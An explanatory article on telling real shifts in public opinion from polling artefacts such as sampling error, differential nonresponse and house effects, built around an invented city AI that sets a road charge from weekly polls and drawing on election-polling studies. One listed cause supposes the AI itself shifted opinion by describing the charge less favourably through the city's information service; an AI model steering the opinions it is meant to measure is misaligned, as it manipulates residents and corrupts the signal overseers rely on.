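# Inferring a Shift in Public Opinion and Deciding Whether an AI Should Act on It

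## One AI, many people and a number that suddenly changes

Some AI systems act on behalf of a whole population, such as the residents of a city or the users of a platform, with no single user to instruct them. They estimate what people want from polls, feedback and the records people leave online, combine conflicting wishes, and change their behaviour when the estimate changes. Survey researchers have long studied how to infer the views of a million people from a thousand answers. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, met both problems when they began to train AI on feedback from large and divided groups.

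When the estimate changes suddenly, the AI observes only an apparent shift, which is a change in the measured signal whose cause is not yet known. It has to infer whether a real shift caused the change. A real shift is a change in what people in the population prefer, even if it fades within a week.

The problem arises in at least three settings. In the first, a company that trains a language model pays people to compare pairs of its answers. The company then combines their choices into one function that scores every possible answer, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the second, a government department uses a language model to read policy documents and responses to public consultations, as *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) describes. In the third, an agent helps to allocate a public resource. *Adaptive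 Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) lists organ exchange, food donation and social services among the areas where AI already informs such decisions.

### The road charge, an invented example

Suppose a city charges drivers a fee to enter its centre and uses an AI to raise, hold or lower the fee according to residents' support for it. Each week a polling firm asks 1,000 randomly chosen residents whether they support the charge. For months the result has been within a point or two of 54 per cent in favour, but this week it was 47 per cent.

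A majority has apparently become a minority, but in a poll of 1,000 the drop is only about seventy answers, from 540 supporters to 470. The AI has to decide what to do with the charge next week, even if that means leaving it alone. The city, its residents, the poll and the numbers are all made up.

### From one user to many

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can ask her. She may answer hastily or change her mind later, but she is the authority on what she wants. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on catastrophic risks from AI, uses the term single/single delegation when one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system, as here, and multi/single delegation when several stakeholders hand a task to the same system. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for the AI to model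 it as one person. The agenda does not specify when this is the case. A small firm with a clear chain of command might qualify, but a city split almost evenly over a road charge would not.

Two conflicting answers from one user suggest a slip or a change of mind, and a few more questions will often show which, but two residents who disagree may both be reporting accurately what they want. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual AI training methods treat the people who give feedback as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) separates two problems: developers may learn one person's preferences wrongly, and people may want incompatible things even if every individual preference stays fixed. In the second case, no single objective can satisfy every stakeholder. Better measurement would not solve this problem, since even a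 perfect census of the city would find both supporters and opponents.

No one can answer for all the residents, either. The mayor may have the legal power to set the charge, but her own view is only one resident's view. The residents never meet as a body to argue and agree on an instruction, as a committee can. Even with a committee, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests, the AI may need a model of how the members deliberate and how much authority each one has in order to understand what their delegate meant.

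*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect. If developers cannot ask all of these people, they must select a smaller group. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing a group that resembles the whole population, as organisers of a citizens' assembly do, or letting people vote for their representatives. Some stakeholders, such as small children, cannot easily express preferences and may need someone else to represent them.

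The AI therefore receives a sample of answers, along with traces such as clicks, complaints, ratings and petition signatures. Even the people who take part reveal only a little each. Polis and Remesh, two platforms for mass online deliberation, let participants vote on one another's opinions, but with thousands of participants, nobody can vote on every opinion. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) presents data from four consultations with more than 90,000 participants and a million votes, or roughly eleven votes per person. Software can fill the gaps by predicting how people would have voted. These predictions then become part of the estimate of public opinion, and they may overstate support for some opinions and understate it for others.

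### Four meanings of "what people want"

In the road-charge example, "what the residents want" could refer to four different things.

A person's preference is what one resident wants for herself, and it may be conditional. A nurse who drives to night shifts might favour the charge during the day and oppose it after ten in the evening. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes similarly conditional wishes about AI, where people do not want something by default but do want it on request, and argues that a choice between two options loses such detail. A person may also have no settled preference. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on kidney allocation, where people can become indecisive when their answers have moral implications. They ask whether the "true" values a researcher might try to recover from such answers correspond to anything real.

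A stated preference is what the resident tells the pollster. It can differ from the preference she holds because the question doesn't let her state her conditions, or because she makes a mistake. Freedman uses a common model of human choice in which people have some probability of mistakenly picking the option they value less, and that probability is higher when the two options are close in value. A nurse who barely cares about the charge could say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday without changing her mind.

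People may also misreport their preferences on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three evaluators who rate an AI's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If she reports 3, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she believes is right. Someone who sees only the ratings cannot tell whether the 0 is her real preference.

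The population preference is the distribution of what the members of a group want. In the city it would include how many residents want no charge, how many want a low one or a high one, and on what conditions. For any two options, *y* and *y′*, Halpern and colleagues reduce the distribution to one figure:

P(*y* ≻ *y′*) = the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers *y* to *y′*

If *y* is the present charge and *y′* is no charge, a value of 0.54 means that 54 per cent of residents would rather keep the charge. The figure does not show how strongly residents feel or which rate the supporters would choose.

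A collective choice requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual preferences into one choice or ranking. Different rules can produce different choices from the same answers. The city might keep the charge whenever more than half of residents support it, or it might require 60 per cent. With 54 per cent support, the city would keep the charge only under the first rule.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, write the whole arrangement as a function:

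*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

Here *f* is the AI system and *X* is its input, which for the city would be the traffic and the present charge. Each *P* contains one stakeholder's stated preferences, and *Y* is the outcome, next week's charge. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, so the formula would include commuters from neighbouring towns even though a poll of residents never reaches them. In a large city *n* might be in the hundreds of thousands, while the AI receives 1,000 answers a week. Because stated preferences may change, all the terms can also become sequences over time. In the example the weekly answers have just jumped, and the AI has to infer what happened among the people it did not hear from.

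### Sample and margin of error

A sample is the part of the population that the pollster questions. If people are chosen purely by chance, the share of supporters in the sample will usually be close to the share in the whole city, though seldom identical. The margin of error specifies how close. Macmillan's *Margin of error and all that*, a passage from a statistics textbook, explains this by imagining that the pollster takes many samples by the same method. In 95 per cent of them, the result would be within that margin of the true figure for the population.

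For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of people who give a certain answer and *n* is the number of people in the sample. With *p* at 0.54 and *n* at 1,000, the margin comes to 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The earlier polls therefore fit a true level of support anywhere from about 51 to 57 per cent, if one takes each of them singly, and this week's poll fits anything from about 44 to 50. A comparison of two polls involves the sampling error of both, so the margin on a change is wider than the margin on either poll.

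*Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), by AAPOR, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, explains that polls have a margin of error because pollsters don't talk to everyone. Enlarging the sample soon brings little benefit, since doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 people takes only about one point off the margin. With 4,000 people the margin falls to 1.5 points, but Scientific American considers a sample that large generally a waste of time, because opinion varies from day to day. Small groups within a poll are a bigger worry. AAPOR gives a margin of 6.9 points for a group of 200, so the city's AI would know much less about a single district than about the whole city. About 5 per cent of polls also miss the truth by more than the margin by chance, so a city that polls every week should expect two or three such misses a year.

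The margin covers only that luck, not errors caused by a confusing question or by residents who refuse to answer. The pollster Burns Roper, quoted by AAPOR in *building trust through more realistic expectations*, called it "meaningless—in fact, highly misleading" because most people take it for the total error. The margin also depends on the pollster choosing participants at random. In an opt-in online poll, people choose themselves, and Barbara Carvalho, who directs the Marist Poll, treats a missing margin as a red flag in PBS's *your guide to understanding polls*. Comments on the city's website and complaints to its transport office have no margin of error in this sense, however many arrive.

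### What could have produced the drop

The fall from 54 to 47 per cent has at least seven possible causes.

- Chance may have put fewer supporters into this week's sample than into earlier ones, with no change in the city at all.
- The mix of people who answered may have changed. Supporters who regard the matter as settled might ignore the pollster's call while angry opponents pick up.
- A cascade may have run through the city, meaning that people adopted a view mainly because others appeared to hold it. A few days of hostile calls to a local radio station could convince listeners that everyone had turned against the charge.
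- Someone may have manipulated the poll, for example by submitting answers in the names of residents who do not exist.
- The polling firm may have combined the answers differently. Suppose that 470 people support the charge, 400 oppose it and 130 are unsure. Support is 47 per cent of the whole sample, but 54 per cent of those with an opinion. If the firm used to leave out the unsure and this week counted them, the figure could drop by seven points while the answers stayed the same.
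- The AI may have caused the change itself. It might have raised the charge last month, or it might run the city's information service and have begun to describe the charge in a less favourable way.
- Residents may really have changed their minds, perhaps because the bus lanes that the charge was supposed to pay for never opened.

Several of these causes can be at work in the same week. Suppose a newspaper reports that the AI is about to double the charge. Some supporters turn against it, opponents who normally ignore pollsters decide to answer, and the sample happens to include slightly too many opponents. Of the seven points, two might come from changed minds, four from the change in who answered and one from chance, but the poll would show only the total. Causes can also cancel out. If support fell while the remaining supporters became keener to answer, the poll could stay at 54 despite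 a real shift.

The causes can also overlap. A cascade that changes what residents want produces a real shift in opinion. If it changes only what they are willing to tell a stranger on the telephone, it shifts their stated preferences but not their actual ones. The AI's influence may likewise change people's opinions or only how they answer.

Whether the shift is real and whether the AI should act on it are separate questions. Support may really have fallen to 47 per cent because a burst water main closed the ring road and left drivers in queues all week. The AI could still have good reason to leave the charge alone, since the anger may pass once the road reopens. In another week, the AI might be unable to tell whether opinion has moved but still be right to postpone an increase due on Monday, because a short delay does little harm and leaves time for a second poll. Evidence about the residents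 can in principle settle whether their preferences changed, but the decision about the charge also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily the city could undo it, and whether anyone gave the AI the authority to decide.

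## How a poll can move when opinion has not

Chance is the easiest of the possible causes to check. Statisticians measure how far it typically moves a poll's result with the standard error, which is the margin of error without its multiplier of 1.96. For the difference between two separate polls, the squares of the two standard errors add up:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

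The standard error of the change is about 2.2 points, so a drop of 7 points is about 3.1 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur in roughly one comparison in 600, or once in eleven years of weekly polling. A drop of 4 points would not have been unusual.

Real polls fluctuate more than this because pollsters weight their answers. A firm that reaches too few young people counts each young person's answer more heavily, so the result depends more on a few people. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, estimate that weighting raises the standard error of some leading polls by 30 per cent, although most firms leave this out of the margin they publish. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) gives a margin of 1.9 points for 3,554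 people, where the simple formula would give 1.6. If the city's polling firm has a standard error 30 per cent larger than the formula implies, the drop is only 2.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a change of that size about once in sixty comparisons. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for any particular week, but a city that polls every week should expect it to produce such a change about once a year.

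### When one side stops answering

Most of the people a pollster approaches never answer. According to Pew Research Center's *Why many polls need to weight on party affiliation or past vote* (2026), the response rate of Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to the low single digits, and a *New York Times*/Siena telephone poll in 2022 had a rate of 0.4 per cent. A low rate does not distort the result if supporters and opponents of an issue are equally reluctant to answer, but the result is distorted if one side becomes less willing than the other, which is called differential nonresponse.

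Let *s* be the true share of residents who support the road charge, *a* the response rate among supporters and *b* the response rate among everyone else. The share of supporters among those who answer, *m*, is

*m* = *s* × *a* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal they cancel out, and *m* equals *s*. Dividing *m* by 1 − *m* gives a simpler form:

*m* / (1 − *m*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *a* / *b*

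If true support is 54 per cent, a poll will show 47 per cent when *a*/*b*, the ratio of supporters' response rate to opponents', is (0.47 / 0.53) ÷ (0.54 / 0.46), or about 0.755. For example, this happens if 5 per cent of opponents and about 3.8 per cent of supporters answer.

Suppose the firm approaches 10,000 residents, of whom 5,400 support the charge and 4,600 do not. If 5 per cent of each group answers, the poll reaches 270 supporters and 230 others, and measured support is 54 per cent. If the supporters' response rate drops to 3.8 per cent, 65 fewer of them answer, and measured support falls to 47 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. The firm would also have to approach about 23,000 residents to get its 1,000 answers, up from 20,000, so its call records might contain a clue. But measured support would fall just as far if supporters kept answering at 5 per cent and angry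 opponents raised their rate to 6.6 per cent, and then the firm would need fewer calls than usual.

Because only the ratio of the two response rates matters, a very small change in who answers can move a poll with a low response rate. When 36 per cent of people answered, the supporters' rate would have had to fall to 27 per cent to produce the same seven-point drop. At 0.4 per cent, it has to fall only to 0.3 per cent, which means one fewer supporter in a thousand answers.

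A pollster who can see the gap may be able to correct for it, even a wide one. In a *Washington Post* poll of the 2026 Senate race in Kansas, 32 per cent of registered Democrats who picked up the phone completed the survey, against 12 per cent of registered Republicans, according to The Blaze's *Even WaPo forced to admit there's a BIG problem with election polling* (2026). The *Post* took steps to compensate. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) shows that polls of that race as a group understated the Democrat's lead by just 0.9 points. The city has a harder task because no register lists who supports the road charge.

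### The first debate of 2012

In mid-September 2012, President Barack Obama led his Republican challenger, Mitt Romney, by about 4 points in the polls. They debated on 3 October, and most commentators thought Obama did badly. Romney then led in nine of the following week's twelve polls. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) argues that this was mostly a phantom swing, an apparent shift caused by a change in who answers polls.

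They found a first sign of this in two Pew polls. Obama's share fell from 51 per cent in September to 46 per cent just after the debate. The share of respondents who said they had voted for him in 2008 also fell, from 47 per cent to 42. The debate could not have changed how anyone voted four years earlier, though it may have changed how people remembered their vote. Because Pew interviewed different people each time, its figures cannot show whether memories had changed or the second poll had reached a smaller share of people who voted for Obama in 2008.

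To find out, Gelman and colleagues used a panel, a survey that asks the same people repeatedly. They offered daily questions to users of the Xbox games console and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people in the 45 days before the election. People gave their age, sex, race, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part. The analysis covers the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate, so the debate could not have changed the party they had reported.

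Xbox users were nothing like the electorate, since 93 per cent were men and two-thirds were under 30. Gelman and colleagues corrected for this by poststratification, which reweights survey answers so that each group counts in proportion to its known share of the population:

estimate = Σⱼ (*N*ⱼ / *N*) × *m*ⱼ

Here *N*ⱼ / *N* is the share of the population that belongs to group *j*, and *m*ⱼ is the level of support among respondents from that group. Two sexes, four racial categories, four age bands, four levels of education and 51 places of residence make 6,528 groups, and some of them had few respondents or none. The researchers therefore used a multilevel regression, which estimates support in each group partly from similar groups. For example, the estimate for older women in Wyoming with degrees draws on other women, other graduates and other people in Wyoming. The researchers took the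 true size of each group from a 2008 exit poll.

With these demographic corrections, the Xbox data showed Obama losing six points in the four days after the debate, much as the ordinary polls did. Gelman and colleagues then added party, ideology and past vote, which raised the number of groups to 176,256. The drop shrank to between two and three points, and Obama never lost his lead. At least half of the apparent swing came from a change in who took part.

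The panel also let the researchers follow individuals, 12,425 of whom answered in both the week before the debate and the week after. Adjusted to match the electorate, their answers imply that about 3 per cent of voters changed their choice. Only 0.5 per cent went from Obama to Romney, and 0.2 per cent the other way. The most common change was from Obama to "other", a category that included the undecided.

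Demographic weighting failed because the partisan makeup of the sample changed within demographic groups. Among white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, for example, a larger share of respondents were Republicans after the debate than before. Weighting could match this group's share of the sample to its share of the electorate, but it could not make up for the Democrats in the group who had stopped answering.

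### What weighting can and cannot repair

The city could try the same remedy by asking respondents how they voted in the last mayoral election. Suppose that half of the residents voted for the mayor who introduced the charge, and that 80 per cent of them support it, compared with 28 per cent of everyone else. Overall support is then 54 per cent. If the mayor's voters lose interest in surveys and make up only 365 of this week's 1,000 respondents, measured support falls to 47 per cent. If the firm weights them back up to half, the estimate returns to 54 per cent. Weighting by age would not help if her voters were equally common at every age.

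The remedy works less well if people's views on the charge affect whether they answer. Suppose supporters respond at 3.8 per cent and opponents at 5 per cent, both among the mayor's voters and among everyone else. Measured support then falls to 75 per cent in the first group and 23 per cent in the second. Giving each group half the weight produces 49 per cent, so the correction recovers only two of the seven missing points. Poststratification assumes that within each group, the people who answer have much the same views as those who don't. That was reasonable in 2012 once party and past vote defined the groups, because these predict a presidential vote so well. A mayoral vote might predict opinions on a road charge much less well.

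*Polls may have too few Trump voters from red America* (2026), an analysis by the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers, found that 15 per cent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters in one national poll, after weighting, lived in the most Democratic zip codes, where he had received only about 7 per cent of his votes. These voters were far more likely than his others to back Democrats for Congress, so the sample could contain the right number of Trump voters and still overstate support for Democrats. The newsletter had earlier described a possible error in the opposite direction, in *Two big questions about the polls right now* (2026). If disillusioned Trump voters no longer admit to having voted for him, those who do admit it are his keenest supporters, and weighting by past vote gives them too much influence.

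### If party loyalty moves too

One objection to weighting a poll by party identification is that party identification is itself an opinion. If a debate turns some Democrats into Republicans, a pollster who weights the sample back to the old balance of parties will erase a real shift. Corwin Smidt, who has studied how party identification changes during campaigns, made this objection in an email that Good Authority, a political science site, published in part. He pointed to panel data from the 1980 campaign in which changes of party lasted, and he doubted that nonresponse could explain all of the swings he had found. He also warned that underestimating a swing can be as bad as overestimating it.

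Gelman and colleagues accept that in the extreme case, where people always name the party they currently intend to vote for, weighting by current party would hide any change in opinion. Their panel avoids this problem because they recorded each person's party before the debate. They also reran the analysis on 327,432 first interviews, in which people gave their party and their voting intention at the same time, and got similar results.

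A panel run by the research organisation RAND is stronger evidence, because it needed no weighting by party to keep its sample stable. RAND questioned 3,666 people every week, paying them two dollars per interview, and about 80 per cent responded. By the formula above, nonresponse alone would produce a seven-point drop only if one side's response rate fell from 80 to about 60 per cent, which is unlikely after one bad debate. Obama's lowest share in the RAND panel after the debate was 51 per cent of the two-party vote, close to the 50 per cent in the Xbox data. In Pew's ordinary polls, his share fell from 55 to 48 per cent.

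Smidt's objection is stronger over longer periods. Pew's yearly reference survey, done mostly by post with a response rate of about 30 per cent, found in 2026 that 47 per cent of American adults were Democrats and 43 per cent Republicans. Strength In Numbers' *Non-voters lean Democratic again* (2026) describes this as a move back towards the Democrats, especially among the young. A pollster who still weighted to the 2024 party balance would hide part of that change. Holding the balance fixed is reasonable for the week around a debate, but over two years the pollster needs a new benchmark. The same would apply to any benchmark the city used for its weekly poll.

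### The Kavanaugh hearing and the late deciders

In September 2018, the US Senate heard an accusation of sexual assault against Brett Kavanaugh, President Trump's nominee for the Supreme Court. SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, was interviewing more than 10,000 people a week about Trump, and his approval rating had been steady at around 44 per cent for six months. After the hearing it jumped to 47 per cent, stayed there for a second week and then faded. With samples this large, chance could not explain the jump. Blumenthal concludes in *Another 'Phantom Swing'?* that the jump came mostly from a change in who answered the survey.

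The Republican share of the sample had risen from 38 to 41 per cent, while approval of Trump within each party had hardly changed. The unweighted sample also contained more rural people and more women without degrees, characteristics that a hearing cannot change. Because the survey always began with the question about Trump, the company also knew whether people who quit partway approved of him. Among people who approved, the completion rate rose from 75.3 to 78.8 per cent.

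However, the completion rate explains only part of the jump. If it stayed the same among everyone else, the formula for differential nonresponse implies that approval would rise from 44.2 to about 45.3 per cent, roughly one point out of three. The rest must come from people who had previously ignored the invitation, whom the completion rate does not cover, or from people who really changed their minds. The evidence on party and place of residence favours the first explanation but does not rule out a small real shift. Blumenthal himself warns against dismissing every new trend as a phantom. The clearest cases, in 2012, 2016 and 2018, all followed events that dominated the national news for days or weeks, and an ordinary political story is unlikely to have the same effect.

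The 2016 campaign produced both a phantom swing and evidence of real change. Blumenthal recounts that after the release of a video in which Trump boasted about groping women, his supporters became less willing than Hillary Clinton's to take part in follow-up interviews. But AAPOR's review of the campaign's polls also found "real late change in voter preferences in Trump's favor" in the final week or so, above all in the states he narrowly won. On this account, many voters were undecided until the last moment, and the earlier polls had correctly recorded their indecision. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) likewise attributes a sizeable part of that year's increase in polling error to the high number of undecided voters. An AI that treated every late movement in the polls as a phantom would have missed this real change in preferences.

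Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017), in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls*, dispute that these voters decided so late. In two national surveys in October 2016, about a fifth of respondents named neither Trump nor Clinton when asked how they would vote. The researchers also asked respondents which candidate they found more truthful if they had to choose. Among those who stated a voting intention, the answer matched it at least 94 per cent of the time. By using this question to assign every respondent to a candidate, the researchers estimated Trump's support to within a percentage point of his final result, weeks before the election. They concede that some respondents may still have been deciding, so their data cannot fully separate late decisions from early ones that people kept to themselves.

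### Steady errors and changing ones

Enns and colleagues also found two different levels of support for Trump among the same respondents, depending on how the question was worded. If the city's polling firm had asked "Do you support the charge?" until last week and "Do you support the charge of £8 a day?" this week, the new wording could have caused the drop.

A firm that never changes its question may still lean consistently to one side because of how it finds people, words its questions or weights the answers. Pollsters call this a house effect. It does less harm to a comparison over time than one might expect. Leaving chance aside, if *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the errors in the first and second polls,

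measured change = real change + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

A constant error distorts the level of support a poll reports but has little effect on the change between polls. If the city's firm always overstates support by three points, the true figures are 51 and 44 per cent, and the fall is still seven points. A constant gap in response rates also nearly cancels out. If supporters always respond at 3.8 per cent and opponents at 5 per cent, a true fall from 54 to 47 per cent appears as a fall from 47 to 40.

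An error that affects only one of the two polls becomes part of the measured change. This can happen when supporters suddenly stop answering, when the firm rewrites its question or when the city hires a new firm. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five firms' final polls in close Senate races and found that their average errors on the lead ranged from 2.10 to 7.15 points. Each average covers only four to six races, so luck accounts for some of the differences. Even so, an AI that compared last week's poll by one firm with this week's by another could mistake a difference between the firms for a change in the city's opinion.

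Election pollsters add a likely-voter filter, a rule for deciding which respondents will vote. The filter can make a change in mood look like a change in preference. Suppose the city planned a referendum and the firm counted only residents who said they were certain to vote. After a week of bad news, some discouraged supporters might say "probably" instead, and the firm would stop counting them although they still wanted the charge. Good Authority mentions a 2004 paper in which Robert Erikson, Costas Panagopoulos and Christopher Wlezien argued that such filters can exaggerate swings during a campaign. The phantom swing in the Xbox data has a different cause, since it appears without any filter.

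### How far polls miss

Researchers can measure all of these errors together by comparing pre-election polls with the election result. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did this for 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95 per cent of the time did so for only 73 per cent of polls in Senate races, 74 per cent in races for governor and 88 per cent in presidential races.

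Much of the excess came from an error shared by all the polls of a race, which averaged about 2 points. Averaging more polls does not remove a shared error, and a larger sample barely reduces the total error. With a fixed error of 2 points, a poll of 1,000 people has a typical total error of about 2.5 points, and a poll of 10,000 has one of about 2.1. For the same reason, doubling the stated margin is only a rough guide. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on total polling error, pointed out that a small, careful survey is often more accurate than a huge online one with a much narrower stated margin. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study of the 4,221 polls, agreed that the factor of two should not become a general rule.

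Evaluations of polls in recent elections usually report the error on the lead, the gap between two candidates. In a two-way race, a one-point error in one candidate's share produces a two-point error in the lead. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found an average error of 3.3 points on the lead across 611 polls in 2024, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. More firms had begun to weight by party or past vote, and AAPOR thinks this probably made the polls agree more closely with one another. But it found no simple method for making polls accurate, and weighting by past vote helped only if a firm also allowed for differences between the past and current electorates.

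In the November 2026 elections for Congress and state offices, polls missed by more and in the other direction. Pew Research Center found that they understated the Democrats' lead by an average of about 4 points across 27 races for senator and governor, and by 4.7 points in the national vote for the House of Representatives. In Texas and Georgia the errors reached 8 or 9 points. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, put the average at 3.5 points over a wider set of races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998.

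| Election | Average error on the lead | Side the polls favoured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points | Democrats | AAPOR |
| 2018 | 0.1 points | Democrats | AAPOR |
| 2020 | 4.6 points | Democrats | AAPOR |
| 2022 | 0.6 points | Republicans | AAPOR |
| 2024 | 2.7 points | Democrats | AAPOR |
| 2026 | about 4 points | Republicans | Pew Research Center |

The figures in this table are smaller than average absolute errors because errors in opposite directions offset each other. AAPOR and Pew also covered different races, but that probably does not explain the change of direction after 2024, which is too large. Between 2024 and 2026 the error moved by more than 6 points on the lead, or about 3 points on a candidate's share, so anyone who compared the two years' polls would have underestimated the swing to the Democrats. Pollsters could not have fixed this in advance by subtracting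 the previous error, because in data going back to 1998, the errors of the previous four elections do not predict the next election's error, according to Strength In Numbers' *Why polls might be underestimating Democrats, not Republicans* (2026).

Morris blames likely-voter filters for most of the miss in 2026. In his own surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14, and their 2024 votes matched those of the people who turned out. The firms that relied most on past turnout to predict who would vote seem to have done worst. He admits that this comparison would miss some kinds of nonresponse, such as Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats avoiding surveys. Pew considered it far too early to name a cause while data on who had voted were still missing.

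The city has no election on the road charge to check its poll against, so the AI can only estimate the error roughly from other polls. If the true margin of error is about twice the stated one, as in the older state polls, then 47 per cent could mean anything from about 41 to 53 per cent support, and a majority may still support the charge. The seven-point fall is stronger evidence, provided that the firm, the question and each side's willingness to answer have stayed the same since last week. The AI can check the first two by asking the firm. To check the third, it needs people whose views the firm recorded before the drop, so that it can see which of them have stopped answering and whether the rest have changed their minds.

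## Testing whether opinion has changed

People sometimes give a different answer to the same question when nothing has happened to change their minds, so interviewing the same residents every week would not by itself show whether opinion has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with a hard moral choice. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, including six pairs of patients that appeared twice in every session. Sessions were up to three days apart, and 404 people passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

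On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less so when the characteristics were evenly split. People who took more characteristics into account also changed their answers more often. Changes were more common when the decision was difficult, so they were not all careless clicks.

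Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate moral change, such as a new conclusion after reflection, from noise caused by tiredness or wandering attention. They argue that an AI should follow moral change and ignore noise, but they could not reliably tell the two apart. The 196 people with the most consistent answers tended to rely on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and stopped reading the rest, and their choices would look the same either way. The study also covered only days and used hypothetical patients, so it does not show how much people's views change over months or when the decision is real.

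### What averaging removes

An AI that follows a whole city can tolerate a lot of individual inconsistency. Suppose every resident has a settled view of the road charge, but one in ten gives the opposite answer in any given week. In a poll of 540 supporters and 460 opponents, 54 supporters will say no and 46 opponents will say yes. Although 100 of the 1,000 people misreport their views, measured support falls by only eight people, from 54 to 53.2 per cent. The error is about the same every week, so it mostly cancels out of comparisons over time, though a true fall from 54 to 47 per cent would appear slightly smaller, from 53.2 to 47.6.

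In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) use this kind of cancellation to explain why public opinion is much steadier than individuals' opinions, an argument they later developed in their book *The Rational Public*. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58 per cent of these questions, the result never moved by as much as 6 points, roughly the smallest change they could distinguish from sampling error. Quick reversals were rarer. Only 31 of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal them showed significant movements in opposite directions within a few years.

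By this standard, a seven-point fall in a week is unusual for a policy question, so the city's AI has reason to check for an error before concluding that residents have changed their minds. However, Page and Shapiro exclude the popularity of politicians, which moves more, and support for a charge that residents associate with one mayor might move more like her approval rating than like support for a policy.

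The cancellation also depends on people making their errors independently. If each person's error has variance *σ*² and any two people's errors have correlation *ρ*, then for *n* people

variance of the average error = (*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

When the correlation *ρ* is zero, the average error shrinks steadily as the sample grows. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about eleven times as large as it would be with no correlation, so the standard error is 3.3 times as large. The variance never falls below *σ*² × *ρ*, however large the sample.

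Errors become correlated when many people react to the same thing. Suppose a week of traffic jams raises the share of supporters who answer no from 10 to 22 per cent, while opponents answer as before. Measured support then falls from 53.2 to 46.7 per cent, even if all of those supporters would return to their usual answer a week later. Averaging cancels independent errors but not a shift that many residents share, whether that shift is a lasting change of mind, a bad mood or a reluctance to admit to an unpopular view. Such shared influences are common. Page and Shapiro themselves found that short-term changes in American opinion depended largely on what had been on television news.

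### Opinion as a hidden level

A standard way to separate movement from noise is to treat opinion as a hidden level that drifts a little every day and that polls measure with error. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, applied this model to the Australian election of 2004. It has two parts:

opinion today = opinion yesterday + random drift

poll result = opinion that day + house effect + sampling error

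The drift averages zero, and its standard deviation determines how quickly opinion can move. The model assumes that each firm's house effect stays the same throughout the campaign.

When a new poll arrives, the analyst moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (poll result − old estimate)

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the variance of the old estimate, including any drift since the last poll, and *R* is the variance of the new poll. The estimate moves further when the old figure is uncertain or the new poll is large. Engineers use the same calculation, called a Kalman filter, to track moving objects with imperfect instruments.

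In the city, this week's poll has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the AI had estimated support at 54 per cent with a standard error of 1 point, *K* would be about 0.29 and the new estimate would be 52. If it assumed that opinion can move quickly, and so gave its old estimate a standard error of 3 points, *K* would be 0.78 and the new estimate would be 48.5. Whether the AI concludes that a majority still supports the charge therefore depends on how quickly it assumes opinion can move.

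An analyst can use past polls to estimate how fast opinion drifts, but after months of calm the estimate will be very low. The model will then be slow to follow the first large jump, and may treat much of it as polling error. If the analyst knows when an important event took place, she can allow for a jump on that date.

Jackman analysed 66 polls by five firms, with more than 72,000 interviews. Their estimates of support for the governing Coalition ranged from 42 to 54 per cent, a wider range than its actual results in 22 elections since 1949. About 41 per cent of the variation came from differences between the firms. After correcting for these, he estimated that Coalition support rose by about 2 points, nearly all in the opening weeks of the campaign. The parties' formal campaign launches had no visible effect.

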